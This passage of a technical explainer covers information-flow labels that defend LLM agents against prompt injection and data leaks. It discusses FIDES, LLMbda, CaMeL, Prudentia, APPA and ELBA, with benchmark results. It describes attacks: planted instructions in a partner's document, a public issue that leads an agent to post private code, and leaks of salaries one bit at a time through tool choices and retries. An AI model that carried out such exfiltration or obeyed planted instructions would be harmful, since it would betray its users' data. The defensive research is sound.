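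- Reading the sheet moves it to the second state, in which the monitor refuses all mail to people outside the firm.

Under this rule, whether the agent may send a message depends on what it has already read, which the list could not express. The rule doesn't depend on detecting a salary in the message, so rounding the figures or putting them into words makes no difference. Noyan proposes a related control that prohibits certain combinations of permissions, in addition to limits for each role and task. Zhou and Zhang's survey covers several systems that keep a history. One of them, Bounded Agents, rejects prohibited combinations of actions within a session, and others check rules against a graph of past events. Such systems can enforce a rule across calls only when the monitor observes all the calls involved.

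Progent can produce a similar effect by changing its policy during the task. After the agent reads the sheet, the model that maintains the policy could propose withdrawing permission to send mail, and this change would take effect automatically because it narrows the policy. But the solver only limits expansions, so nothing guarantees that the model will propose the narrowing.

The history rule works well in Mara's original task, where the agent doesn't need the salary sheet. If it opens the sheet by mistake, the monitor blocks the email, and Mara can start again in a new session. In the changed task, the agent must read the sheet to work out the total, and after that it can't send Alice anything. The rule would block a list of salaries, but it would also block the total that Mara wants to share and a message saying only that the project is on schedule. Mara could approve an exception, but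 she would then have to check the message for salary information herself.

Lecture slides from Aarhus University (2025) contrast the policy "No public output after secret input", which is the history rule, with "Public output does not depend on secret input". A message that the project is on schedule breaks the first policy if the agent has read the salaries, but it complies with the second if the agent would have written the same message whatever the salaries were. A record of which calls the agent made, and in what order, can't show whether it would have. The two-state monitor tracks only whether the agent has read the sheet, so it treats a sentence based on the salaries the same as one based on Mara's notes.

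## Labels that follow the data

Unlike the two-state monitor, which keeps its record on the session, information-flow control attaches a label to each file. The label states who may learn the file's contents, how far its source may be trusted, or both. When the agent derives something from the file, software labels the result too, and a reference monitor compares that label with the destination before anything leaves. The software can work out the restrictions on combined data from the restrictions on each input, so nobody has to write a separate rule for every combination of files.

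### From military secrecy to a lattice

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula published the best-known early version in 1973, to formalise the US Department of Defense's policy on classified information. In their model each file has a classification, from Unclassified up to Top Secret, and each user or program has a clearance. Two rules use these levels:

- A program may not read a file above its own level.
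- A program may not write to a file below its own level.

The ban on reading up is an ordinary access check, but the ban on writing down restricts what a program can do after it has read something. A program running at Secret can't save any text in an Unclassified file, even a weather forecast, so it can't use that file to pass on secrets. Bell and LaPadula's model added this flow control to ordinary permissions, which it kept as a further rule.

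Sometimes people need to release part of a secret document. The Bell-LaPadula model therefore exempts "trusted subjects" from its ban on writing information to a lower classification level, provided that somebody has shown them to be trustworthy. A language model that strangers can influence through a document is a poor candidate for that exemption.

Bell and LaPadula dealt only with secrecy. Kenneth Biba's model, from the same decade, reverses their rules to protect integrity. A program may not take input from a source less trustworthy than itself, and it may not write to anything more trustworthy. Under these rules, the partner's document could not influence the component that chooses who receives Mara's mail.

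Dorothy Denning's lattice model of 1976 gives both kinds of rule a common mathematical form. It starts with a set of labels and a relation ⊑, which means "may flow to". The relation is a partial order, so it meets three conditions:

- a ⊑ a, so data may stay where it is.
- If a ⊑ b and b ⊑ c, then a ⊑ c, so a detour can't reach anywhere that a direct route could not.
- If a ⊑ b and b ⊑ a, then a and b are the same label.

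The order is "partial" because, for some pairs of labels, neither ranks above the other. For example, a firm might want no data to pass between its legal files and its medical files in either direction.

Any two labels also have a join, written a ⊔ b, which is the least restrictive label that both may flow to. Software labels anything derived from two sources with the join of their labels, which keeps the restrictions of both and adds no others. A full lattice has an opposite operation, the meet, but tracking data needs only the join.

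*Formalization of security* (Barthe, 2026) gives the two smallest useful examples. The symbol ⊑ means "may flow to". For confidentiality, the labels are Public and Secret, with Public ⊑ Secret. For integrity, they are Trusted and Untrusted, with Trusted ⊑ Untrusted. Trusted is at the bottom because trusted data may go anywhere, while untrusted data must stay out of places that need trusted input.

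### Joining the labels on Mara's files

For office work, a set of permitted readers is a more useful label than Secret. Data may flow from a label with readers A to a label with readers B if B ⊆ A, because the flow must not add readers. The join of two such labels is the intersection of their reader sets.

Suppose that Mara, her colleague Tom and Alice may read the project notes, and that Mara and HR, which runs payroll, may read the salary sheet. If the agent writes a draft from both files, the draft's label is

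{Mara, Tom, Alice} ⊔ {Mara, HR} = {Mara, Tom, Alice} ∩ {Mara, HR} = {Mara}

Only Mara may read the draft, so the monitor won't send it to Alice. It also wouldn't send it to HR, who may not read the notes. As with the history rule, rewording the salaries makes no difference, because the label depends only on the draft's sources.

The join carries over the sources' restrictions but adds no new ones, so it works less well where harmless files combine into something sensitive, as the notes and the staff list did in the new engineer's case. If only the firm's employees may read the staff list, the intersection excludes Alice and the monitor blocks the email. But if Alice may read both files, the join also lets her read anything derived from them, including the new engineer's salary.

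Integrity labels spread the same way. The join of Trusted and Untrusted is Untrusted, so once the agent has read the partner's document, its whole context is untrusted. A firm that wants more detail can label data with the set of people who may have written it. The join is then the union of those sets, because anyone who could have influenced either source could have influenced the result. Each file an agent mixes in can remove permitted readers or add possible writers, but not the reverse.

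A system can track confidentiality and integrity together by giving each piece of data a pair of labels and joining each part separately:

| Text | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Project notes | Trusted | Mara, Tom, Alice |
| Salary sheet | Trusted | Mara, HR |
| Partner's document | Untrusted | Mara, Alice, Bob |
| Notes and salary sheet | Trusted | Mara |
| Notes and partner's document | Untrusted | Mara, Alice |
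| All three | Untrusted | Mara |

The method also works when nobody is attacking. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to reply to his unanswered emails. One, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the sales but may not see them yet. Once the agent has read both, the permitted readers of its reply are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it may not send the reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the intersection would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could have sent the reply without anyone's approval.

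### The labelled loop in FIDES

In 2025 researchers at Microsoft described FIDES, a system that builds labels into the agent loop. It separates the planner, which decides what to do next, from a surrounding program that carries out the decision. In the basic version, the planner keeps the conversation so far and a single label for all of it. The loop runs as follows:

1. A message arrives with a label. By default, the user's request and the developer's standing instructions are trusted and public.
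2. The planner adds the message to the conversation and joins the message's label to the conversation's label.
3. The planner sends the conversation and the list of tools to the model. The model's reply gets the join of the labels on both, whatever the reply contains.
4. If the reply asks for a tool call, the choice of tool and every argument get the reply's label.
5. The surrounding program checks the labelled call against the policy and stops the call if it fails.
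6. If the call passes, the tool runs.
7. The program labels the tool's result, along with any stored data that the tool may have changed.
8. The result becomes the next message, and the loop returns to step 1. It ends when the model gives a final answer, which also has a label.

Step 7 uses the formula

ℓ_result = ℓ_f ⊔ (the join of ℓ_a over all arguments a) ⊔ (the join of τ(x) over all x in R(f))

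Here ℓ_f is the label on the decision to call tool f, ℓ_a is the label on an argument, R(f) is the set of stored items that the tool may read, and τ(x) is the label on item x. The decision's label counts because the decision can affect what the tool returns. If the partner's document led the agent to search for a particular name, the document influenced the search result, even if the search covered only trusted files.

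A tool that may read a whole mailbox would give every result the strictest label in the mailbox. FIDES therefore lets tools label parts of a result separately, so an email's date can be trusted even when its body is not.

Step 3 matters most for a language model. With ordinary code, software can often trace which inputs went into which output. Nobody can do this reliably for a sentence a model generates, so FIDES assumes that everything in the context influenced it. This assumption is safe but pessimistic, and it leads to label creep, in which restrictions build up until the agent can do almost nothing.

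In Mara's task, the conversation starts as trusted and public. After the agent reads the notes, the conversation is still trusted, but only Mara, Tom and Alice may read it. Reading the partner's document makes it untrusted and limits its readers to Mara and Alice. Every later reply from the model has that label, including any request to email the report.

### Two rules for tool calls

FIDES's designers give two basic policies for step 5:

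- **Trusted origin.** A call with real consequences may go ahead only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted.
- **Permitted readers.** A call that sends data out may go ahead only if everyone who will receive the data is one of its permitted readers.

Checking that data has a trusted origin defends against prompt injection, and checking who may read it defends against leaks. With the second check, even a hijacked agent can send data only to people allowed to read it, which limits the damage from a prompt injection but doesn't prevent it.

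A system can require both rules or combine them in other ways. Microsoft publishes an example policy for an agent that posts messages to a team's chat channel. It allows the message if the context is trusted. If the context is untrusted, it allows the message when every member of the channel may read it, and otherwise it asks a human. Applied to Mara's email, the rules give these results:

| What the agent has read | Recipients | Trusted origin | Permitted readers | Microsoft's example policy |
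|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Alice | Pass | Pass | Send |
| Notes and salary sheet | Alice | Pass | Fail | Send |
| Notes and partner's document | Alice | Fail | Pass | Send |
| Notes and partner's document | Alice and Bob | Fail | Fail | Ask Mara |

If a report must pass both rules, only the one based solely on the notes is sent. The report Mara asked for also uses the partner's document, so it fails the trusted-origin rule even though Alice is allowed to read all of it.

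Microsoft's example policy allows that report and blocks the copy to Bob, but it would also allow a message to Alice containing salaries. The policy rests on the idea that an outsider can't have caused a disclosure from a trusted context, so the user presumably intended it. Security researchers call this robust declassification, where declassification means an authorised release of restricted data. The presumption is sensible for a person, but less so for an agent that may have opened the salary sheet by mistake. Microsoft warns that a model's mistake can lead to anything the agent could do for its user. Mara's salary leak can happen without an attacker, so the permitted-readers rule has to apply in trusted contexts too.

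These rules have moved beyond research prototypes. In May 2026 Microsoft released FIDES as part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, according to the company's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). Microsoft also worked with GitHub on an experimental version for Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent. This version keeps one label for the context and attaches it to each tool call.

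The GitHub version addresses an attack that researchers demonstrated on coding agents. An outsider posts an issue (a public request or bug report) asking for information from the user's private code. An agent working through the issues reads it, opens the private code and posts the answer publicly. With labels, reading the issue marks the agent's context as untrusted, and opening the code marks it as private. The policy forbids an agent with both labels from posting publicly. An agent that works only on public code, or only on private code, can work without interruption. Microsoft says the experimental version doesn't yet cover all of GitHub's tools or support other companies' tool servers.

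### What the labels guarantee

In FIDES, the program blocks every consequential call the model requests while the context is untrusted, whether or not the model recognises an attack. This is a stronger guarantee than a low rate of successful attacks in a test, but it holds only if the labels are accurate, the designers know everything that each tool may read or change, and every call passes through the loop. Zhou and Zhang also list accurate labels among the things such systems depend on.

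By default, FIDES also does not check the agent's answers to the user, which it treats as harmless, so the partner's document could still cause the agent to give Mara a misleading summary. FIDES does not check queries to the model either. If another company hosts the model, the salary sheet goes to that company unchecked unless the developer also applies the policy before each query.

For confidentiality, FIDES's designers prove a property called explicit secrecy. Suppose that all stored data is either low, meaning that an outsider may see it, or high, meaning that he may not. Two stores d₁ and d₂ are low-equivalent, written d₁ =_L d₂, if all their low data is the same. They could differ in the salaries, for example. Now fix the sequence of steps that the agent takes, and let g be the function that describes the effect of those steps on the store. Explicit secrecy requires that

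if d₁ =_L d₂, then g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

Along any given path, then, changing the secrets doesn't change what the outsider can see. The definition doesn't cover whether different secrets would have sent the agent down a different path.

Noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982, does ask this. Let run(d) be the result of the whole program when it starts from store d and chooses its own steps. Noninterference requires that

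if d₁ =_L d₂, then run(d₁) =_L run(d₂)

The Aarhus slides state this policy as "Public output does not depend on secret input". Barthe notes that the basic integrity rule, that untrusted data must not influence trusted data, is another instance of it.

An agent can satisfy explicit secrecy and still leak information through its choice of action. Suppose Mara's agent has two tools that each send Alice a fixed message, either "Budget confirmed" or "Please call about the budget". The agent reads the salary sheet and sends the second message if the lead engineer earns more than £60,000, and the first otherwise. Explicit secrecy holds because, once the agent has chosen a tool, the salaries don't affect the words Alice receives. But if Alice knows how the agent chooses, she can infer from the message whether the engineer earns more than £60,000. Noninterference fails because changing the salary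 can change the message.

The permitted-readers rule doesn't catch this, since it checks the data in a call's arguments and these calls have none. The leak is only one bit, a yes or no. But if the agent could be led to make such choices repeatedly, halving the range each time, 17 of them would reveal any salary below £131,072 to the pound.

FIDES's designers accept this gap because they think full noninterference would be too restrictive. It would essentially forbid any call that may change low data after any call that may have read high data, as the two-state monitor does. Web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on Android phones, make the same compromise. The compromise seems reasonable for accidental leaks, since an agent is unlikely to spell out a salary in yes-or-no choices by mistake, but an attacker might well make it do so.

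### A machine-checked proof of noninterference

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a small programming language for writing agents, LLMbda, which is meant to close the gap. Every value has a label, and every step of a program passes the labels on. The conversation with the model also has a label. A program can copy the conversation for a side task and discard the copy afterwards, or clear the conversation and start again.

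To track choices that depend on secret data, LLMbda also labels the program's current position, using an established technique called a program-counter label. If a program branches on a secret condition, everything it does inside that branch counts as secret. In the budget example, the choice between the two messages would be secret, so a check on this label could refuse both.

Even this is not enough if software labels only what the program actually does. Garby and colleagues demonstrate the problem on CaMeL, an earlier defence for agents that also tracks labels, with a variation on an example from the 1970s. An attacker wants to know whether a bank balance exceeds some threshold:

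1. The program sets two public variables, *tmp* and *rich*, to true.
2. If the balance exceeds the threshold, it sets *tmp* to false.
3. If *tmp* is true, it sets *rich* to false.
4. If *rich* is true, it emails the attacker.

With a large balance, step 2 makes *tmp* false and secret. The program skips step 3, so *rich* stays true and keeps its public label, and the email goes out. With a small balance, the program skips step 2, so *tmp* is still true and public. Step 3 then makes *rich* false, and no email goes out. In both cases *rich* is public when the program reaches step 4, although its value depends on the balance. The information leaks through the step that the program skips, because CaMeL doesn't change any labels there.

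LLMbda prevents the equivalent leak through a conversation by stopping the program with an error if a secret branch would add to a conversation with a public label. Stopping can reveal one bit, because someone may notice that no answer came. Most systems of this kind tolerate that leak, but Garby and colleagues point out that it becomes serious if the program can retry. CaMeL's retry loop runs outside the part that tracks labels, so an attacker can use retries to extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

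Their main theorem covers every program in the language, including agents that ask a model to write code and then run it. It is a form of noninterference with two adjustments. A model's replies are partly random, so the theorem compares the probabilities of the visible results and not the results of a single run. It also allows secrets to affect whether a program finishes. Let μ and ν be the probabilities of the visible results for two starting points that differ only in their secrets, and let div(μ) and div(ν) be the chances that the program fails to finish. The statistical distance Δ(μ, ν) is half the sum, over all visible results, of the differences between the two probabilities. It satisfies

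Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2

If the program always finishes, the right-hand side is zero, so an observer learns nothing. If it fails to finish 10% of the time with one set of salaries and 20% with another, the distance is at most 0.15.

A second theorem concerns endorsement, the authorised exception that lets a program treat untrusted data as trusted. Endorsement deliberately weakens the protection of integrity, but the theorem shows that it can't also release secrets, even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. For example, an agent could endorse a category that a model has extracted from an email without weakening the label that protects the salaries.

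Garby and colleagues checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. They also wrote LLMbda's interpreter in Lean, so the theorems apply to the software that actually runs the agent. To their knowledge, no other agent software that calls a language model has this property.

The proof simplifies the model to a fixed rule that gives the probability of each reply to a given conversation, with each reply drawn independently. The theorem doesn't require the model to be honest or competent, and it holds even if an attacker controls the code that the model writes. But the model must have no other source of information. The proof would not apply if a hosted model retained the salaries from an earlier conversation, because it could then bring them into a new one that the software had labelled public.

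The network connection to the model is also outside the verified code. The theorem doesn't cover timing either, because it concerns only the final conversation and result. LLMbda treats unlabelled data as trusted and public, so forgetting to label the salary sheet would leave it unprotected without violating any theorem.

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori to test whether such strict rules leave room for useful work, and ran it on the banking tasks in AgentDojo. With GPT-5.2 and no attack, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs. In Garby and colleagues' own tests of CaMeL, it completed 32 with its policies off and 18 with them on. Across three models, Randori resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 runs. The comparison with CaMeL is rough because the 48 runs repeat only 16 tasks, and banking is only one of AgentDojo's four settings.

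When an agent's code fails, the agent normally shows the model the error and asks for a new version. Under Randori's labels, if the error contains untrusted data, the new version is untrusted too, and so is everything it does. Randori therefore runs the code on artificial data until it works, and only then runs it on the real account.

It also lets the model's code endorse some data, because a request such as "find my friend's payment details on their website and send them $50" requires using payment details from an untrusted web page. The model chooses what to endorse before it receives any outside data, but Garby and colleagues acknowledge that overusing endorsement could let injections through. Without endorsement, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 of 48 with the model Qwen3.7-plus, and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5.

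## Keeping restricted data out of the planner's view

The main objection to labels is label creep, which follows from assuming that everything in the context influenced whatever the model writes. Once Mara's agent has read the partner's document, the trusted-origin rule blocks it from even emailing Alice to say that the report will be a day late.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), which introduced FIDES, explains that the assumption is needed because labels can't be tracked precisely through a model. The systems that followed in 2026 have not overcome this. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pessimistic rule and warns that the context's label can quickly become too restrictive. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that the label can only tighten,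 so if it blocks an email, no further reading can unblock it. With p possible readers and q levels of trust, the label can tighten at most p + q − 1 times, which is six times for five people and two levels of trust.

Some researchers have tried to track influence more precisely. Costa and colleagues describe work by Siddiqui and colleagues that looks for the part of the context that influenced a response, then has the model regenerate the response from that part alone. The new response needs only the labels of that part. RTBAS estimates influence from the model's attention weights or from another model's judgement. Regenerating the response is safer because the final text actually has fewer sources, whereas an estimate can be wrong and attackers have an incentive to make it wrong. FIDES instead keeps restricted text out of the conversation from the start.

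### Variables and a second model without tools

FIDES builds on the dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans and has tools but never reads untrusted text, and a second model reads the text but has no tools. In FIDES it works like this:

1. A tool returns a result, and the program around the planner compares the label on each part of the result with the label on the conversation.
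2. If a part's label is more restrictive, the program stores that part in a variable, together with its label, and puts only the variable's name in the conversation. The conversation's label stays as it was.
3. The planner can use the name as an argument in a later tool call, and the program swaps in the contents before it checks the call. The argument keeps its own label, separate from the label on the decision to make the call.
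4. If the task requires a model to read the text, for example to summarise it, the planner sends a question and the variable's name to the second model. The program stores the answer in a new variable, with the join of the labels on everything that went into it.
5. If the planner must know something about the text before it can choose its next step, it can demand an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. The software running the second model then rules out any output that doesn't fit the form, and the planner inspects the short answer.
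6. The planner can also inspect a whole variable. The text then enters the conversation, and its label does too.

In Mara's task, the conversation is still public when the agent reads her notes, which only three people may read, so the program stores them as #notes. The partner's document becomes #partner. The planner asks the second model to write a status report from #notes and #partner, and the program stores the result as #report. Finally the planner requests an email to Alice with #report as its body. The parts of that call now have different labels:

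| Part of the call | Source | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to send | Mara's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Recipient (Alice) | Mara's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Body (#report) | Notes and partner's document | Untrusted | Mara, Alice |

Costa and colleagues suggest a policy for such calls that requires the decision and the recipient to be trusted, but not the body. Alice is also allowed to read the body, so the email is sent. In the basic loop, the same report failed the trusted-origin rule because every part of the call had the label of the whole conversation.

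Only the second model reads the line about Bob, and it can't send mail or choose recipients. The variables therefore protect Mara's choice of recipient, but they don't ensure that the report Alice reads is accurate. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email containing an instruction to produce an empty summary. A dishonest partner could similarly get the second model to write that the project is on schedule when it isn't. A policy could also require the message body to be trusted, but then the agent couldn't send anything based on the partner's document.

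They also make mistakes with the salary sheet easier to undo. If the agent opens the sheet, the program stores it as #salaries and keeps its contents out of the conversation. If the planner then passes #salaries to the second model along with the other files, only Mara is permitted to read the resulting report, so the program blocks the email. The planner can then ask for a new report without #salaries, whereas the two-state monitor would have blocked mail for the rest of the session.

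Hiding the salaries from the planner doesn't help when Alice needs the total labour cost. The second model can add them up, but the total has the sheet's label, and limiting the answer to a single number doesn't change who may read it. Kravchenko and colleagues likewise say of their own system that checking the form of an answer doesn't declassify it. Someone with the authority to release the total still has to approve it.

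### When the next step depends on the data

Whether the planner can do its job without reading the files depends on the task. Let D be the set of states that the stored data might be in when the task starts, and ⟦t⟧(d) the set of sequences of tool calls and final answers that complete task t when the data is in state d. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if

⋂ ⟦t⟧(d) over all d in D ≠ ∅

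A task is data independent if at least one sequence of actions works whatever the files contain. Mara's report is such a task, because the agent can read two files, have the second model summarise them and email the result to Alice without knowing their contents. Suppose she adds, "If the partner's document mentions a delay, don't send the report, just ask Alice for a call." The right sequence now depends on what the document contains, so the task is data dependent.

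FIDES handles this with a yes-or-no question. The second model reads #partner and answers whether it mentions a delay, and the planner inspects the answer and picks one of the two emails. Strictly, the conversation now contains untrusted information, so the trusted-origin rule would block both. FIDES therefore lets a label include the form of the data, ordered by how much information it can carry:

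yes/no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text

A developer can write a policy that lets an untrusted yes or no influence an email but stops untrusted free text from doing so. A yes or no carries one bit, and a choice from a list of eight carries three. Under this policy, the partner can make the agent switch between Mara's two emails but can't pass it Bob's address. In Zhou and Zhang's terms, the document settles a choice within what Mara has authorised but can't expand what she has authorised.

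The limit applies to each answer separately. The join of two yes/no labels is still a yes/no label, so a hundred answers get the same label as one, although together they could spell out a short message. A developer who relies on this exception would also have to limit the number of questions. Even one answer can matter a great deal. If the question is whether an invoice is genuine, a dishonest sender could pass off a fake invoice by controlling only that answer.

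Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by hand to see how often the problem arises. Only 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks were data dependent, but 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the messaging tasks were. Hiding text therefore suits office and travel tasks much better than banking and messaging tasks.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks, in which an attacker tries to make the agent do something other than the user's task. Costa and colleagues paired each user task with every injection task in the same setting and gave the attacker knowledge of the agent's tools. GPT-4o, from 2024, served as both the planner and the second model.

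FIDES's variables make successful injections rarer, but the guarantee comes from the policies. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner, which hides nothing, and 21 succeeded when FIDES's variables were used. Those 21 succeeded because GPT-4o could inspect a hidden text and then keep working, with nothing to stop its next call. With the policies switched on, no injections succeeded in either case.

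The zeros reflect corrections made by hand. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still recorded 3 successful attacks against FIDES with policies on, and about 20 against the basic planner. Costa and colleagues attribute these to calls that the scorer counted even though the policy had blocked them, actions that the policy permitted, and attacks that changed some text without changing what the agent did. Mara might still worry about the last kind, since it would include a false status report.

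Costa and colleagues also used AgentDojo's attacks to choose their labels, marking a field as untrusted if any attack used it. This is a reasonable way to test enforcement, but a firm labeling its own mail does not know which fields future attacks will use.

The next table gives the share of user tasks that the agent completed when there was no attack, in per cent.

| Setting | Basic, policies off | Basic, policies on | FIDES, policies off | FIDES, policies on |
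|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| Messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 63.8 | 47.6 |

The second column shows the effect of label creep. The policies stopped the basic planner from completing more than half its banking tasks and nearly four-fifths of its messaging tasks. FIDES's completion rate fell far less under the policies, and with them on it averaged about 8 percentage points higher than the basic planner's. Without the policies, though, FIDES completed fewer tasks than the basic planner, because GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to use the second model when it should have.

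The travel tasks are the exception because most of their tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no data reaches anyone who isn't allowed to see it. The policies therefore hardly affected the basic planner, and the variables only hindered FIDES. With o1, a reasoning model from December 2024, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with the policies enforced, and its average lead over the basic planner grew to 16 points.

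Many of the remaining failures occurred because the policies worked as intended. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what an attacker would want it to do. A few successes were accidental. In one task, the agent is supposed to change the user's password if it notices a suspicious transaction. The program had hidden the transaction descriptions from GPT-4o because they were untrusted, so GPT-4o judged by the amounts alone, decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password. The policies allowed this because the amounts were trusted, and it counted as a completed task.

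Costa and colleagues tested only part of this design. Their version hid untrusted data but not confidential data, which it left to the policies. It also didn't use fixed-form answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well yes-or-no questions work in practice.

### Showing the planner the rules

FIDES's planner doesn't know the policies. It may inspect a variable out of curiosity and find out only afterwards that it can no longer send mail. Kolluri and colleagues' system, Prudentia, adds three things to FIDES to prevent this:

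- The description of each tool states its policy, and the planner can see the label on its own conversation.
- Before it inspects a variable, the planner has to explain why it needs to and list the calls it intends to make afterwards.
- The planner can ask the user to endorse a hidden text, which then enters the conversation as trusted.

Endorsement can spare the user many interruptions. Kolluri and colleagues describe an email that lists ten jobs, each of which needs a protected tool. The user has to approve ten calls if the planner reads the email without endorsement, but the agent can do all ten jobs if the user endorses the email first. The planner can skip endorsement when it has no protected calls left to make, for instance when it only has to tell the user what an email says.

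For confidentiality, Prudentia has the user approve each disclosure separately. It doesn't offer an equivalent single approval that declassifies a whole text, because Kolluri and colleagues think the right answer depends too much on the situation. Mara is therefore asked whether to send Alice this particular total, which seems like the right question.

Kolluri and colleagues also object to the way that earlier papers, including the one on FIDES, measured the cost of labels. Those papers compare an agent that may never break a policy with an agent that nobody checks. In practice, many products without labels ask the user before every consequential action, and that has a cost too. Their measure, TCR@k, is the share of tasks that the agent completes with at most k approvals from the user. TCR@0 describes an agent working alone. On AgentDojo with GPT-5, from August 2025, the results were as follows:

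| Planner | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals over all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

By this measure, labels help even the basic planner, which completes more tasks alone once the software can identify which calls are safe. Prudentia completes almost as many tasks alone as it does with unlimited help, but it needs a capable model. With GPT-4o, it completed 42.5% of tasks without approvals, compared with 50.3% for FIDES. It also uses many more tokens, so a task with GPT-4o cost roughly 4 to 6 US cents, compared with 2 to 3 cents for FIDES and about 1 cent or less for the basic planner with labels.

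No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues counted the calls that would have needed approval and assumed that a user would approve the harmless ones and stop an attack. They acknowledge that frequent requests lead people to approve without looking, which is a good reason to want fewer requests. But a careless endorsement can do more harm than a careless approval, which allows only one call. If a user endorses an email with a hidden instruction, that instruction is trusted for everything that follows.

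Prudentia did even better on WASP, a test of agents that use web browsers. It hid everything that users had written on two simulated websites and never needed an approval. No attack succeeded with any of four models, while 15% to 61% of attacks succeeded against the basic agent. However, the only legitimate tasks in WASP are posting a comment and upvoting a post, and neither depends on the hidden text.

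### Disposable branches

A permanent division between two models is not the only way to keep text away from the planner. APPA, the system that Kravchenko and colleagues built, uses an ordinary agent that can start a temporary copy of itself, called a branch, when it needs to read something risky. Suppose that Mara's agent wants to know whether the partner's document reports a delay. It would proceed like this:

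1. The agent fixes the form of the answer, such as a yes or no and a number of weeks between 0 and 52. Free text is not an option.
2. The branch starts with a copy of the agent's conversation and the same label, so it can't shed any restrictions that already apply.
3. The branch reads the document, and only the branch's label tightens.
4. APPA checks that the branch's answer has the agreed form, passes it to the agent and discards the branch's conversation.

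Unlike FIDES's second model, a branch can use tools, subject to its own label. Discarding a branch doesn't undo what it has done outside the conversation, so APPA keeps one log of completed actions for the agent and all its branches. As with FIDES, the answer may be false. Whoever sets up the system decides whether the agent should treat it as trusted.

Before a call, APPA also works out what the agent's label would be afterwards and checks that label. One of the tools in its tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single step. The agent hasn't read anything confidential before that call, so a check on its current label would let the call through. If APPA refuses a call, it reports what would make the call possible. Depending on the case, the agent might complete an earlier step it missed, get approval for that one call, have an approved tool remove the sensitive parts, or use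 a branch.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models from 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. The agent completed 87% to 91% of its work on Bench-Corp (20 long office scenarios) and 64% to 77% on AgentThreatBench (24 security tasks). The runs repeat the same few tasks many times, so they are weaker evidence of security than 1,320 different tasks would be.

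Two versions of FIDES did far worse on Bench-Corp, completing 36% to 46% of the work and allowing 26% to 35% of the attacks to succeed. But Kravchenko and colleagues openly acknowledge that they configured both versions themselves and that their policies left out many of the rules Bench-Corp tests, such as sending something exactly once or only to a named recipient. The comparison shows what happens when an agent runs without the rules it needs, and provides little evidence about FIDES itself.

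Removing parts of APPA provides better evidence. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the complete system finished 88% of the tasks in Bench-Corp. It finished 56.5% without branches and 35% without the suggested remedies, though no attack succeeded in either case. An agent that stops at every refusal is just as safe but finishes far fewer tasks.

### Agents that write programs

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates planning from data more strictly than FIDES. As later papers describe it, a planner model writes a complete program from the user's request before reading any data, and a second model without tools extracts what the program needs from untrusted text. The program can include branches that the planner wrote in advance, but the planner can't add a new step after seeing a result. FIDES's planner can, but its label then becomes more restrictive.

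*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) drops the requirement to write everything in advance. In its system, ELBA, the agent writes programs in Haskell, where a program's type specifies what effects it may have on the outside world. A checker rejects any program with the wrong type before it runs. To act on something it has learned, the agent writes a program that calls a new agent, and the checker requires the new agent's programs to have the same type or a stricter one.

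ELBA tracks labels with LIO, an existing Haskell library with published proofs of its soundness. LIO keeps a current label that becomes more restrictive as a program reads data. A program can also run part of its work in isolation and receive the result sealed and labelled, which leaves the program's own label unchanged. An agent that hands the partner's document to a sub-agent in this way gets the same protection that a second model would give, but the sub-agent can still use any tool that its label permits. Zhou and colleagues see this as a generalisation of the dual-LLM pattern. Because LIO already exists, nobody has to write and trust a new label tracker for agents.

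With policies on, ELBA completed about twice as many of AgentDojo's messaging tasks as CaMeL in tests using Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. The comparison was small, covering 21 user tasks from one of AgentDojo's four settings. ELBA also used a new style of policy, so some of the difference may come from the policies rather than the system's design.

All four models resisted all 105 attacks in both systems, even with the policies off. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their tests because leading models now ignore its planted instructions without help. FIDES's fall from 152 to 0 therefore reflects a danger that newer models largely resist, at least in this form. But a determined attacker would not reuse old instructions. Kolluri and colleagues cite a study by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks got past a combination of two defences inside the model every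 time, and past twelve others about as easily. Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, consistently defeated the defences of GPT-5.5.

Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated an attack that always works. Whenever a sub-agent received a planted instruction, they deleted its real task and left only the attacker's text, so the sub-agent did what the attacker wanted. Each model went through 735 runs:

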